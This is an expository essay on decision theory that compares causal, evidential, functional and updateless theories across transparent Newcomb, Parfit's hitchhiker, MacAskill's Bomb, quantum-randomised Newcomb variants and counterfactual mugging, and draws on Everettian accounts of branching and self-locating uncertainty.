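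The words "on seeing both boxes full" are essential. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz has the predictor simply forecast whether a participant one-boxes, but some agents would make any such forecast false. For example, an agent might take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty. The predictor would then be wrong whether or not it filled the second box. To avoid this, it has to forecast what she would do after one particular observation.

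The best policy depends on which observation that is. A policy specifies what to do after each possible observation, and here the agent has four to choose from. The table gives their expected payoffs when the predictor is right 99% of the time. The first column of figures follows Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation, and the second applies the same method to a different predictor.

| Policy | Predictor forecasts her choice on seeing a full box | Predictor forecasts her choice on seeing an empty box |
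|---|---|---|
| One box if full, one if empty | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Both boxes if full, both if empty | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Schwarz criticises FDT for recommending one-boxing even when the second box is visibly empty. That criticism applies to the second predictor, against whom the best policy is to leave with nothing if the box is empty, but not to Yudkowsky and Soares's version. Their predictor never considered what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, so FDT allows her to take the $1,000 if she sees one.

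Yudkowsky and Soares explain how an agent who sees that the box is full can still find a reason to leave the $1,000. She regards her present thoughts as her procedure running on the observation "full". The predictor has forecast what that procedure would return, but her body runs it only if the box is full. When she imagines it returning "take both", she imagines that her body is probably facing an empty box and thinking something else. She therefore uses "I" to refer to a calculation that her body might never have run.

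### Choosing a policy before the evidence

Wei Dai proposed a general method for such cases in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates its publication to 13 August 2009, before the method was called "updateless decision theory". An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before she takes any observation into account and then keeps to it.

Dai imagines an AI agent that knows its own source code, S, and must return an output, Y, for an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. Dai treats the world as a program that may run S several times, on different inputs. The agent doesn't know which of many possible programs the world is. For each possible Y, it works out how those programs would run if S returned Y whenever its input was X, then picks the output with the highest expected utility.

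It does not start by using X to rule out worlds. A world where nothing depends on what S returns for X turns out the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the choice. But a world containing an accurate forecast of what S would return for X still counts, even if X shows that the agent is in a different world. In Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, such a forecast determines whether the agent would have won a prize if a coin had landed the other way.

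An updateless agent can still learn. Dai describes an urn with five red and five white balls, which the agent draws one at a time. Before each draw, it states the probability that the ball will be red, and it is scored on its accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball is red. An agent that adopted this policy in advance would give the same answers as one that revised its beliefs after every draw.

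MacAskill objects that an updateless agent who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, and has since found that she prefers hummus, would have to choose avocado. This overlooks the fact that a policy can depend on what she learns. Demski replied that "take hummus if you turn out to prefer it" is such a policy, and that it is better in advance than always taking avocado. An updateless agent departs from ordinary practice only when her choice after one observation affects situations in which she would have observed something else.

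Dai's original method chooses one output for the input the agent has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version that chooses the whole policy at once. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

*EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),*

where the sum is over possible histories *E*, *M(f, E)* is the probability of a history if she adopts *f*, and *U(E)* is its utility. She finds the best mapping before she has any input, and afterwards only looks up what it prescribes.

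Choosing the whole policy helps when instances with different evidence need to coordinate. Suppose one copy of an agent sees a red light and another sees a green one, and both win a prize if they write down different letters. A copy who considers only her own letter has to guess the other's, whereas choosing a policy such as "A for red, B for green" settles both letters. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to choose among policies. The formula in their paper varies one output at a time, but this makes no difference in the problems they discuss there.

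Updateless choice gives "you" a wider meaning than Soares's account of exact copies, in which the word refers to all of them until they see different things. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) expresses a similar idea as "You're all your copies at once" and applies it to Sleeping Beauty, who can act as if it were both Monday and Tuesday until she finds out the day. But finding out does not change an updateless agent's policy. If "you" refers to the policy, it includes both the agent who sees a full box and the one who sees an empty box, and each acts for the sake of both.

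### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which this advice is easier to accept. A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce payment, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying about her intention to pay. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Now that she is safely in the city, should she pay?

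Both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money, because she is already safe. If she knew beforehand that she would reason this way, she couldn't have promised sincerely, and the driver would probably have left her behind. An updateless agent compares the two policies as they look from the desert:

*pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990;*

*don't pay: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −$990,000.*

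Paying is the better policy by $979,010. One-boxing on seeing the full transparent box is better than always two-boxing by the same amount, because the two problems have the same structure. The rescue corresponds to the million, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind.

Many people would pay the driver but still take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because death in the desert is more vivid than an empty box, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. A two-boxer can reply that if gratitude explains why paying seems right, then the boxes case, which involves no gratitude, may show what is rational for someone who cares only about money.

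Schwarz develops this reply by proposing to build a successful agent by changing what it wants, leaving CDT alone. For example, someone with a strong sense of pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and refusing will be rational according to CDT. Similarly, a hitchhiker who would hate to break her word has an ordinary causal reason to pay. She can also sincerely promise to pay, so the driver rescues her.

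Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent are both looking at a million dollars, the CDT agent leaves with $1,000 more. The FDT agent does better only if we also count her greater chance of seeing the million at all. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but denies that it makes one-boxing rational for someone who can already see the money.

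### A visible bomb

The hardest case for the updateless view is Bomb, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to forecast her choice. It put a bomb in Left if it forecast Right, and otherwise put nothing in either box. It errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note explaining that it had forecast Right and so had put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or any later prediction.

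CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 for Right. FDT recommends Left, because if her procedure returned Left, the simulation would also have chosen Left, and the box would almost certainly have been empty.

The advance calculation depends on how bad the death would be. Let *D* be its cost in dollars. With the policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb, the agent finds a bomb only if the predictor errs, so her expected loss is *D* × 10⁻²⁴. With the policy of taking Right, she pays $100 unless the predictor errs, in which case she sees that Left is empty and takes it for nothing. The Left policy is therefore better in advance if

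*D × 10⁻²⁴ < 100 × (1 − 10⁻²⁴),*

which means that *D* must be less than about 10²⁶ dollars. Someone who put the cost of her death at $10 million would expect to lose 10⁻¹⁷ dollars by the Left policy and almost exactly $100 by the other. Given that valuation, the Left policy would still be better with any error rate below about one in 100,000.

One reader of MacAskill's essay complained that the tiny probability of a horrible death distorts people's judgment. He thought most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried the same risk, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The objection still applies to this less gruesome case, because an agent who sees the fine and takes Left knowingly pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100.

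### What the simulation saw

Commenting on MacAskill's essay, Dai pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw two empty boxes, it took Left, since Right costs $100. In that case, an agent who sees a bomb knows the predictor made a mistake. The prediction didn't depend on what she would do on seeing a bomb, so the updateless advice is to take Right, and the theories agree.

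They disagree if the simulation saw a bomb and read the note. The researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that the agent should then take Left because she is almost certainly the simulation. How likely she is to be the simulation depends on what she expects herself to do, as the following calculation shows. The calculation extends his remark and is not a published result.

Suppose the predictor runs one simulation, always shows it a bomb and the note, and acts on the simulation's choice except when the predictor makes its one-in-10²⁴ mistake. The agent cares about what happens to the original, whether she is the original or the simulation. She follows CDT, treats the other instance's policy as fixed, and uses the thirder's rule, giving each position a credence proportional to the number of instances she expects there.

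| | She expects the other instance to take Left on seeing a bomb | She expects it to take Right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the original sees a bomb | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost 1 |
| Credence that she is the simulation | Almost 1 | About 1/2 |
| If she is the simulation | Left almost certainly saves the original's life | Left almost certainly saves the original $100 |
| If she is the original | Left kills her, while Right costs $100 | Left kills her, while Right costs $100 |
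| Better choice for her | Left | Right, if *D* is above about $200 |

The first two rows assume that she has the same policy as the other instance. If both take Left on seeing a bomb, the simulation always sees one and the original almost never does, so if she sees a bomb, she can be almost certain that she is the simulation. The Left policy is stable because switching to Right would put a real bomb in Left, and the original, still following the old policy, would take Left.

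If the simulation and the original both take Right, they both see a bomb in nearly every case, so she is about equally likely to be either. Switching to Left is then equally likely to save $100 or kill her. As long as her death would cost more than about $200, she should stay with Right, which makes this policy stable too.

CDT with self-locating uncertainty therefore allows the agent to take either Left or Right, and it doesn't use the advance calculation to choose between them. If *D* were above 10²⁶ dollars, Right would be the better policy in advance, but an agent who expected the other instance to take Left would still have reason to take Left too.

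She also can't safely shift from one policy to the other gradually. An agent who tosses a fair coin whenever she sees a bomb has a 1/2 chance of facing a real one and then a 1/2 chance of taking it, so she dies with probability 1/4. Even an agent who takes Right 99% of the time and Left 1% of the time has about a 1% chance of dying. An updateless agent avoids this by comparing the two complete policies directly.

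The result changes if the agent is selfish about the particular instance she is. She should then choose as if she were the original, as she should when a predictor simulates her in Newcomb's problem. Here that means taking Right, however unlikely she thinks it is that she is the original. Dai noted that updateless decision theory can't represent this attitude, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world, not to histories with one instance marked as "me". Dai considered this a real problem for applying the theory to humans, who may have such selfish values.

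Another commenter answered that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said that someone who had not bound herself could still reasonably take Right, and that he wasn't sure how to reply to such a person.

MacAskill could insist that the agent is certain she is the original, but a conscious simulation that had read the same note would be equally certain. She therefore needs a reason to think that the predictor ran no such simulation. Armstrong recommends taking Right if the predictor used no simulation and the agent knows that it forecast Right. An updateless agent would still take Left if the forecast depended on her policy.

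### Whether it is irrational to take Left

MacAskill bases his case against Left on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if an agent is certain about the state of the world and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it, and that FDT's recommendation in Bomb is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

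Schwarz reaches the same verdict about a milder case, in which someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, the person should not pay, because the blackmailer would probably not have targeted someone who refuses. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because it is too late to avoid the blackmail, but he admits that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

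Demski answers that the agent who finds a bomb after adopting the Left policy is like a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds, whose loss doesn't show that the bet was unwise. A commenter, Vaniver, compared critics of FDT to people who call the victims of a plane crash foolish for having boarded. These comparisons support adopting the policy, but not necessarily carrying it out, because the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right, while a passenger on a falling plane can no longer choose to stay at home.

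Demski's more important argument is that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it, and should judge the agents by how they do under that arrangement as a whole. If someone had put a bomb in Left and charged $100 for Right without making a forecast, FDT would recommend Right. Bomb is a different problem because the agent's policy helps determine whether she faces a bomb. MacAskill sees no reason to judge an act by what happens in possible worlds the agent knows she isn't in.

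Several commenters noted that the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the hitchhiker should not pay. MacAskill can accept this because he applies CDT to characters and dispositions as well as to acts. On his view, it may be best to be the kind of person who pays, even though paying is the wrong act.

### Choices that contradict the problem statement

Soares denies that FDT's advice passes up a guaranteed payoff. He thinks the hitchhiker is mistaken to imagine reaching the city and keeping the money, because a driver who predicts accurately would never have brought her there if she were going to keep it.

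Soares illustrates this with a person who is offered a cookie or a bonk on the head and told that she will choose the bonk. The cookie is more attractive, but taking it would make the description of the problem false, and the description doesn't specify what she would get in that case. In the hitchhiker's problem, being in the city similarly implies that the hitchhiker will pay. But here the description does specify that if she wouldn't pay, she dies in the desert. Soares therefore thinks the hitchhiker should compare paying with dying.

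The same reasoning applies to Bomb. The agent learns from the note that she will take Right. If she would take Left instead, and the predictor reasoned correctly, there is no bomb. She should therefore compare paying $100 with taking an empty box for free.

Predictors can make mistakes, so Soares divides such problems into cases. A driver might reason correctly about the hitchhiker 95% of the time and otherwise guess at random, and so be right 97.5% of the time. Everyone agrees on how to weigh the two cases, and that the hitchhiker should keep the money if the driver guessed. The dispute is only about what she should do if the driver reasoned correctly.

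Carlsmith asked whether the hitchhiker could reply that she is already in the city, so if she doesn't pay, the driver's forecast must not have depended on her choice, and she is right not to pay. Soares answered that this argument wrongly treats the driver's accuracy as something the hitchhiker controls.

His answer is strongest while the agent is undecided, because she can't yet tell whether the prediction was wrong. But suppose she knows that she always takes Left in such situations. When she sees the bomb, she can infer that the predictor made a mistake, and even Soares agrees that the prediction then gives her no reason to take Left. To follow her policy anyway, she has to keep giving the two cases the weights they had before she saw the bomb. Pointing out that her choice would contradict the problem statement doesn't explain why she should keep those weights.

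Soares accepts that critics can instead deny that the hitchhiker would be in the desert if she failed to pay. Schwarz makes this objection about the boxes. He argues that if a box is empty and nothing someone does can affect its contents, then in ordinary English she would get an empty box if she took it. He advises FDT's defenders to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to say only that she should suppose FDT had a different output. That would make the theory clearer, but its defenders would still have to explain why this supposition should guide someone who can see the bomb.

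### Advice about commitment

A 2026 proposal gives up the claim that taking Left is rational. On this view, theories such as FDT are about which commitments an agent should make, and decision theory proper is about which choices are rational. Everyone can agree, for example, that a person who might be blackmailed by an accurate predictor should commit beforehand to refusing, because the predictor will then not bother to threaten her. She could also make a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance.

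A hitchhiker who has made this commitment pays the driver out of loyalty to her earlier self, although she would be richer if she didn't. In Bomb, taking Left would be disastrous, but it would keep a good commitment. The agent can think of herself as one person with a past, and needn't identify with versions of herself who see an empty box. The proposal leaves open whether a real person could keep such a commitment when her life was at stake.

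This is close to MacAskill's view that the best disposition can produce a wrong act, and it makes the advice in Bomb easier to understand. But a causal reasoner has a reason to make the general commitment only for predictions that nobody has made yet. Yudkowsky and Soares note that, by CDT's own standard, an agent should stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for those already under way.

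The proposal's answer is that, before committing, hardly anyone has been modeled by a predictor closely enough for this to matter. That is reasonable for people in ordinary life, but it doesn't help someone whose predictor died long ago. If she first thinks about these problems with the bomb already in front of her, she has no earlier commitment to keep, so loyalty to her past self gives her no reason to take Left. An updateless agent would take Left whether or not she had committed to it beforehand.

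## Predicting an agent whose choice depends on a quantum event

An updateless agent's policy covers every observation she might make, including ones she never makes. In the transparent-box problems, only one of the observers that the policy covers needs to be real. If a quantum event determines what she sees or does, and the many-worlds interpretation is correct, all of them are real, each in a separate Everett branch. It is then unclear which of them "you" refers to. The predictor also has a new difficulty, because it has to fill the boxes once for an agent who will take one box in some branches and two in others.

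### Who the agent is before she looks

In Soares's covered coin example, the coin has been tossed but nobody has looked at it. Soares holds that "you" still refers to one person at this point, and that there is no fact about which of the two later observers she already is.

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, hold instead that by this moment the toss has already produced two people, one in each branch, who have exactly the same thoughts. Each can sensibly wonder which branch she is in, even if she knows the complete quantum state of the universe. Her uncertainty is self-locating, like that of Elga's man who learns that he has a duplicate.

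Physicists can write the state after the toss either as one observer alongside a coin that has split, or as two branches that each contain a coin and an observer, and the two expressions are mathematically equal. Sebens and Carroll prefer the second description, because otherwise whether an object has split would depend on how somebody divided the world into parts. They accept the odd consequence that events in the Andromeda galaxy are constantly splitting people on Earth, who notice nothing. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, thinks the problems with their proposal are probably fatal.

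This uncertainty arises even if nobody covers the coin. Sebens and Carroll estimate that branches separate within 10⁻²⁰ seconds when an ordinary instrument records a result, whereas a thought takes tens of milliseconds. Every observer is therefore briefly ignorant of her branch. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) extends the idea further, suggesting that almost all our beliefs, apart from those about fundamental physics, are beliefs about our location in a branching reality. But Sebens and Carroll agree with Soares that before the toss, someone who knows the physics knows that both results will occur and has nothing to be uncertain about.

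In *Branching and Uncertainty*, Saunders and Wallace (2008) argue that she is uncertain even then, because speakers cannot say in advance which branch is theirs. They draw on David Lewis's account of personal identity, which implies that there were two people all along, exactly alike until the split. In *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis*, Tappenden (2008) replies that a central, seemingly innocuous assumption of their proposal is questionable. One difficulty is that the two people share every word they utter before the split, so it is hard to see how "I" could refer to just one of them. On Parfit's rival account, there is no fact about identity beyond the physical and psychological connections between the earlier and later people, and both later observers continue the earlier person's life equally well.

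Sebens and Carroll use "you" for a physical instance that does not know which branch it is in. Soares uses it for everything that shares the person's full mental state, which includes the copies in both branches until they see the result. An agent who identifies with her decision procedure doesn't need to choose between these descriptions. After the result is seen, one of her successors runs the procedure on "heads" and the other runs it on "tails", so her policy determines what both of them do. Which description she uses matters more when she asks whose rewards to count, or what she can learn from having survived.

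### How much each branch counts

Sebens and Carroll object to giving every branch equal credence, as Elga does with duplicates, using a case like this. A quantum coin has landed, and the agent has not looked. There are two branches, so her credence in tails is 1/2. Then, out of her sight, someone tosses a second quantum coin, but only in the branch where the first landed heads. There are now three branches, and counting them equally would reduce her credence in tails to 1/3, although nothing has happened to her or to the first coin. If she goes by branch weight, her credence in tails stays at 1/2, and the two heads branches get 1/4 each.

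Their principle is that her credences about one system should not depend on changes elsewhere. They use it to show that she should give equal credence to two branches of equal weight. Suppose one screen shows a heart in one branch and a diamond in the other, while a second screen shows a club with the heart and a spade with the diamond. The diamond and the spade must then have the same probability, because they appear in the same branch. If someone rewires the second screen so that the spade appears with the heart, those two must have the same probability instead. But rewiring the second screen should not change her credence in what the first shows, and the spade still has half the weight. So the heart and the diamond must have been equally probable before the rewiring.

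This makes splitting different from duplication within a branch. In a quantum version of Sleeping Beauty, heads leads to one waking and tails leads to wakings on both Monday and Tuesday in the same branch. Sebens and Carroll give the thirder's answer, a probability of 1/3 for heads, because each of the three possible wakings is in a branch of weight 1/2. If a second quantum coin instead decides which day she wakes after tails, each tails waking is in a branch of weight 1/4 and heads has probability 1/2. The answers differ because a second waking in the same branch counts that branch's full weight again, while splitting the branch divides its weight between the two wakings.

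These are rules for belief after a split. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent must use the same weights for decisions made before the split, and Wallace (2009) turned his argument into a theorem in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. The Born rule is the standard rule that the probability of a quantum result is its squared amplitude. Under Wallace's assumptions, an agent who knows she is in a branching universe must prefer the act with the highest expected utility, calculated with branch weights as the probabilities.

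He assumes that she can arrange measurements with any weights, deliver any reward in every branch, and discard the record of a result while keeping the reward. He also assumes that she ranks her options consistently, that her plans agree with her later selves' preferences, and that tiny changes to two options do not reverse her preference between them. She cares about the rewards and the physical state of her branch, but not about the number of branches.

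Suppose an agent can bet on heads or tails of a quantum coin, with the same prize for either bet and equal weight on the two results. After either bet, her successors can erase the record of how the coin landed without losing anything they care about. Both bets then lead to the same physical state, in which branches with half the total weight contain the prize and the rest do not, so she must value the bets equally. If the weights are unequal, she can split the larger branch. A prize in a branch of weight 2/3 is worth as much as the same prize in two branches of weight 1/3 each, because the split changes nobody's reward.

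The assumption about the number of branches is disputable, because someone might want as many successors as possible. Wallace replies that branches have no definite number and that branching never stops, so nobody could act on such a wish. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) identifies problems in the formal proof and suggests corrections, but treats the justification of the assumptions as more controversial. The philosopher Huw Price also objects that an agent may have preferences about several branches at once.

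An agent who accepts the theorem bets as though only one result will occur and each result's probability equals its weight. She knows how to balance her successors' interests, but still has to decide whether the predictor's calculation is another place where she makes her choice.

### What the predictor can forecast

The many-worlds interpretation leaves the ordinary Newcomb problem almost unchanged, because a reliable calculation gives the same result in nearly all the branch weight. A predictor that works out what a committed one-boxer will do is no more likely to reach different answers in different branches than a calculator is when adding 2 and 2. The predictor's decision therefore doesn't generally split the world into a branch with a full box and a branch with an empty one, nor does the agent's decision generally split each of these again. Stray quantum events in the agent's brain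 might make her take both boxes in a few branches, but their weight is normally small enough to ignore.

The problem does change if she deliberately lets a quantum coin toss decide. Suppose she will take one box in branches of total weight *p* and both boxes in the rest. The predictor fills the opaque box before the split, so its contents are the same in every later branch. Its forecast is right in branches of total weight *p* if it puts in the million, and 1 − *p* if it leaves the box empty. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, even if it knows the complete quantum state of the agent and her coin.

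The predictor can't make a single forecast that matches both acts. It can still forecast perfectly what her decision procedure returns, which is "toss the coin and do what it indicates". The standard problem doesn't specify what the predictor should do with this knowledge, since the predictor can only fill the box or leave it empty.

### Two tails

The narrator of *Cheating Omega*, an online post, tries to profit from this. Before the predictor fills the boxes, he commits himself to tossing two quantum coins, taking both boxes if both land tails and otherwise taking only the opaque one. One-boxing has a weight of 3/4, so a predictor that has to make one forecast should choose one-boxing. It puts in the million, and his average payoff is

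*3/4 × 1,000,000 + 1/4 × 1,001,000 = $1,000,250.*

This is $250 more than he would get by always taking one box. More generally, if he takes both boxes with weight *q*, he gains $1,000 × *q*, as long as *q* is below 1/2 and the predictor still forecasts one-boxing. The gain can approach $500 but not reach it. The gain stays the same if the predictor sometimes reverses its forecast by mistake. With a 1% error rate, the plan with two coins yields $990,250 on average, compared with $990,000 for always taking one box.

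The post goes too far in concluding that Newcomb's problem is no longer "Newcomblike" for someone with quantum dice, because the contents of the box still depend on a forecast of his policy. If he let *q* rise above 1/2, the predictor would forecast two-boxing and he would lose the million. The post also miscalculates the advantage of two-boxing over one-boxing against a predictor that guesses at random, which is $1,000, not $500.

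The plan also doesn't remove the conflict between the policy and the single instance. If both coins have landed heads, the opaque box already holds the million, so taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more, and a causal reasoner who had not bound himself would take both. A predictor that foresaw this would have left the opaque box empty. The reasoner therefore needs either a binding commitment or a reason to follow the policy that was best before the toss, just as he would without the coins.

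The post admits that the argument does not seem to need the many-worlds interpretation. If each coin has only one result, which nobody can foresee, the plan has a 3/4 chance of paying $1,000,000 and a 1/4 chance of paying $1,001,000, so its expected value is still $1,000,250. An ordinary die would work equally well if the predictor could not work out how it would land. A pseudorandom number generator would not, because the predictor could run it too. The man whom Death pursued to Damascus also benefited from an unpredictable coin, and that example did not involve branches.

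In the discussion below the post, its writer suggested one way the many-worlds interpretation might make a difference. If there is only one future, a predictor who could see it would know how the coins will land. If there are several branches, a predictor who saw them all would have no single result to match. But this matters only if the predictor can foresee a random event, and the writer accepted that no physical predictor could. Otherwise, the interpretation only changes the average from one over possibilities, of which only one is real, to one over successors who all exist. If Deutsch and Wallace are right, the agent should act on the average in the same way in either case.

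### Other rules for filling the box

Readers of the post proposed changes to the predictor's rule that would make the coins useless. The table gives the average payoffs for three policies under the original rule and the proposed ones.

| How the predictor fills the opaque box | Always one box | Both boxes only on two tails | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full if one-boxing has more than half the weight | $1,000,000 | $1,000,250 | $1,000 |
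| Empty if the agent will deliberately randomise | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Filled in proportion to the weight of one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $750,250 | $1,000 |
| Contents linked to the coins | $1,000,000 | $750,250 | $1,000 |

The plan fails under Nozick's rule that the opaque box is empty if the agent consciously randomises. As one reader pointed out, this rule is in the first endnote of his original paper. The agent gets $1,000 only in the branches where she takes both boxes, so randomising is worse than always taking both.

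Another reader suggested requiring a probability of exactly 1 for one-boxing, but others objected that nobody could satisfy this. A person might die before choosing, or something outside her control might change her choice. The objection is even stronger if every physically possible act occurs in some branch, however small its weight. A threshold avoids this problem. If the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing has a weight above 99.95%, the small chance of an ordinary accident doesn't stop it from filling the box, and an agent who randomises up to the limit gains less than 50 cents. Neal's agent, facing three simulations, gained eight cents in a similar way.

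Nozick's wording avoids the objection too, because it applies only to conscious randomising. A committed one-boxer whose brain misfires in a few branches has not randomised on purpose, whereas someone who consults a coin has, even if the coin almost always leads her to take one box. The predictor therefore has to look at how an agent decides as well as at the weights of her acts, and it treats two agents with the same weights differently if only one of them randomises on purpose.

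Filling the box in proportion to the weight of one-boxing is less arbitrary. An agent who one-boxes with weight *p* finds $1,000,000 × *p* in the opaque box in every branch. Her average payoff is the same as against Neal's predictor with a single simulation, so it is again highest at *p* = 1.

One reader thought the agent should one-box half the time and expect $250,000, but *p* = 1/2 gives $500,500, and always one-boxing gives $1,000,000. The predictor can also be perfectly accurate under this rule, because it reports the weight of one-boxing, which has a single value before the split. It no longer has to choose between two acts that will both occur.

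A third proposal was to entangle the contents of the box with the coins. The box would hold the million in every branch where at least one coin lands heads, and blank paper of the same mass where both land tails. An agent who follows the two-coin plan then gets $1,000,000 in branches with three quarters of the total weight and $1,000 in the rest. The prediction matches her act in every branch, which the predictor could not achieve by filling an ordinary box in advance.

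The post's writer doubted that the predictor could get access to the coins or keep the box isolated from its surroundings. He also objected that any decision theory can handle the problem if the box's contents can change after the choice. But the contents depend on the coins, not on what the agent does after seeing them. If the coins land heads, she can still abandon her plan, take both boxes and get $1,001,000, so a causal reasoner has the usual reason to two-box. The objection would be right only if the predictor linked the box to her act, so that taking one box caused the million to be there.

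### A predictor that destroys its mistakes

*Cheating Omega* ends with a predictor that can't predict. As the narrator takes out his phone to toss the coins, the predictor tells him that it guesses by tossing its own quantum coin. It fills the box if the coin indicates one-boxing and destroys the universe if the guess is wrong, so every surviving player sees a perfect record.

The narrator lists the eight combinations of the predictor's guess and his own two coins. He deletes the four in which the universe ends and averages the payoffs in the rest, which gives $750,250. If he always took one box, every surviving branch would contain $1 million, so he decides to do that.

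He need not have deleted anything. A coin that gives each guess equal weight will match his choice in half the weight, whatever he chooses. Let *V* be the value he places on a destroyed branch. The two simplest policies are then worth

*one-boxing: ½ × 1,000,000 + ½ × V; two-boxing: ½ × 1,000 + ½ × V.*

One-boxing is better by $499,500 for every value of *V*. Even a causal reasoner who takes herself to be one instance agrees, provided that she doesn't know which guess was made in her branch and assigns destruction the same value in both branches. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes ends her world instead of gaining her an extra $1,000. Since the predictor never modelled her, its accuracy is no evidence that her procedure ran anywhere else.

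Whether lost branches count matters if the predictor's coin is biased. Suppose it guesses one-boxing with a weight of only 1/100. If the agent takes one box, the survivors all have a million dollars, but 99% of the weight is destroyed. If she takes both, the survivors have only $1,000, but 99% of the weight survives. She should take one box if she ignores the lost branches, but both if she counts them and thinks destruction is much worse than missing out on a million dollars.

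*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* examines whether an agent may ignore the branches in which she dies. The paper calls people "immortalists" if they think that a person facing instant death in some branches should always expect to experience surviving. "Mortalists" think she should treat the danger as she would in a world with only one future. Sean Carroll is a mortalist because many people want to avoid sudden oblivion, and the branches where it happens are as real as the others. The philosopher David Papineau adds that a person with half her weight in surviving branches has only a 50% chance of survival. He argues that it is a mistake to be certain of survival beforehand because a survivor will be certain of it afterwards.

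The paper replies that Papineau assumes objective chances, which do not exist in a universe where every result occurs. It distinguishes the question of what will happen from the question of where one should expect to find oneself, and holds that only branches with a living successor are relevant to the second. It concludes that nothing objective decides which question should guide a selfish person, though it calls the immortalist's intuitions more appealing. Wallace was sceptical of such reasoning in *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), an unpublished paper whose claims he no longer necessarily endorses. He noted that the reasoning would make an agent indifferent between receiving a reward in every branch and receiving it in some while being annihilated in the others. He treated this as an exception confined to contrived cases.

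The immortalist argument gives little reason to ignore the branches that Omega destroys. It covers only value that comes from a person's own experience, and destroying a branch also kills everyone else in it. The paper also limits the argument to cases where no time passes between the branching and the person's awareness of her fate. But Omega makes its guess before the player chooses, so on Sebens and Carroll's account there are two players for a while, and neither can assume that she is the one Omega will spare.

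The delay also affects what a player can infer from the predictor's record. After 20 games, the only branches left are those with a perfect record, and their total weight is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Suppose a player who has survived all 20 games wonders whether Omega can predict or only destroys the branches where it was wrong. If her survival counts as evidence, it favors prediction by a factor of about a million. But if she was bound to find herself in a surviving branch, the record is equally likely under both explanations and favors neither.

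Papineau holds that a survivor learns that *she* survived, which is more than learning that somebody did. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that this makes sense only if she could have been one of the people who died. That requires both something like Lewis's account, on which different people existed before the split, and a fact about identity that no observation could reveal. On Parfit's account, after an instant death "I" can refer only to the survivor. The paper adds that Papineau's reasoning would also rule out a popular explanation of why physical constants permit life, namely that there are many universes and observers can exist only in the hospitable ones.

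With Omega, the survivor may not need Lewis's account. If two players existed after each guess, each could wonder whether Omega would destroy her branch, and the survivor then learned that it would not. The record would then be strong evidence that Omega can predict. On Soares's account, the survivor was both players until they observed different things, and it is harder to say what she has learned.

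The same difference explains why the narrator, as he reaches for the box, is tempted to toss one more quantum coin to decide, so that he can be sure of having some future from that point. If he has resolved to take one box and is in a branch where it is empty, nobody will continue his life from there. A fair coin would give him a surviving successor whether the box was full or empty. This could appeal to an immortalist who identifies only with the instance in her own branch. If "you" refers to the players in both branches, she already has a successor without the coin. Tossing it would still leave half the total weight destroyed, and would reduce the survivors' average from $1,000,000 to $500,500.

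## Whether gains in other Everett branches count as the agent's own

After a quantum event splits an agent between branches, her successors can no longer affect each other physically, but a predictor can still make one successor's reward depend on what another would do. An agent who knows which branch she is in may then have to choose between keeping her money and following a policy that enriches a successor in another branch.

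### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) describes a case in which Omega asks an agent for $100. Omega never lies, and it tells her that it tossed a fair coin that landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She knew nothing about the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

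Judged before the toss, a policy of paying on tails is worth

*½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950,*

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If she had heard about the game in time, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused, and even a causal reasoner would have had good reason to sign. Since she did not, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the $100. An updateless agent pays.

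This is harder to accept than paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker is alive because she is the kind of person who pays, but Nesov's agent has gained nothing from being that kind of person and never will.

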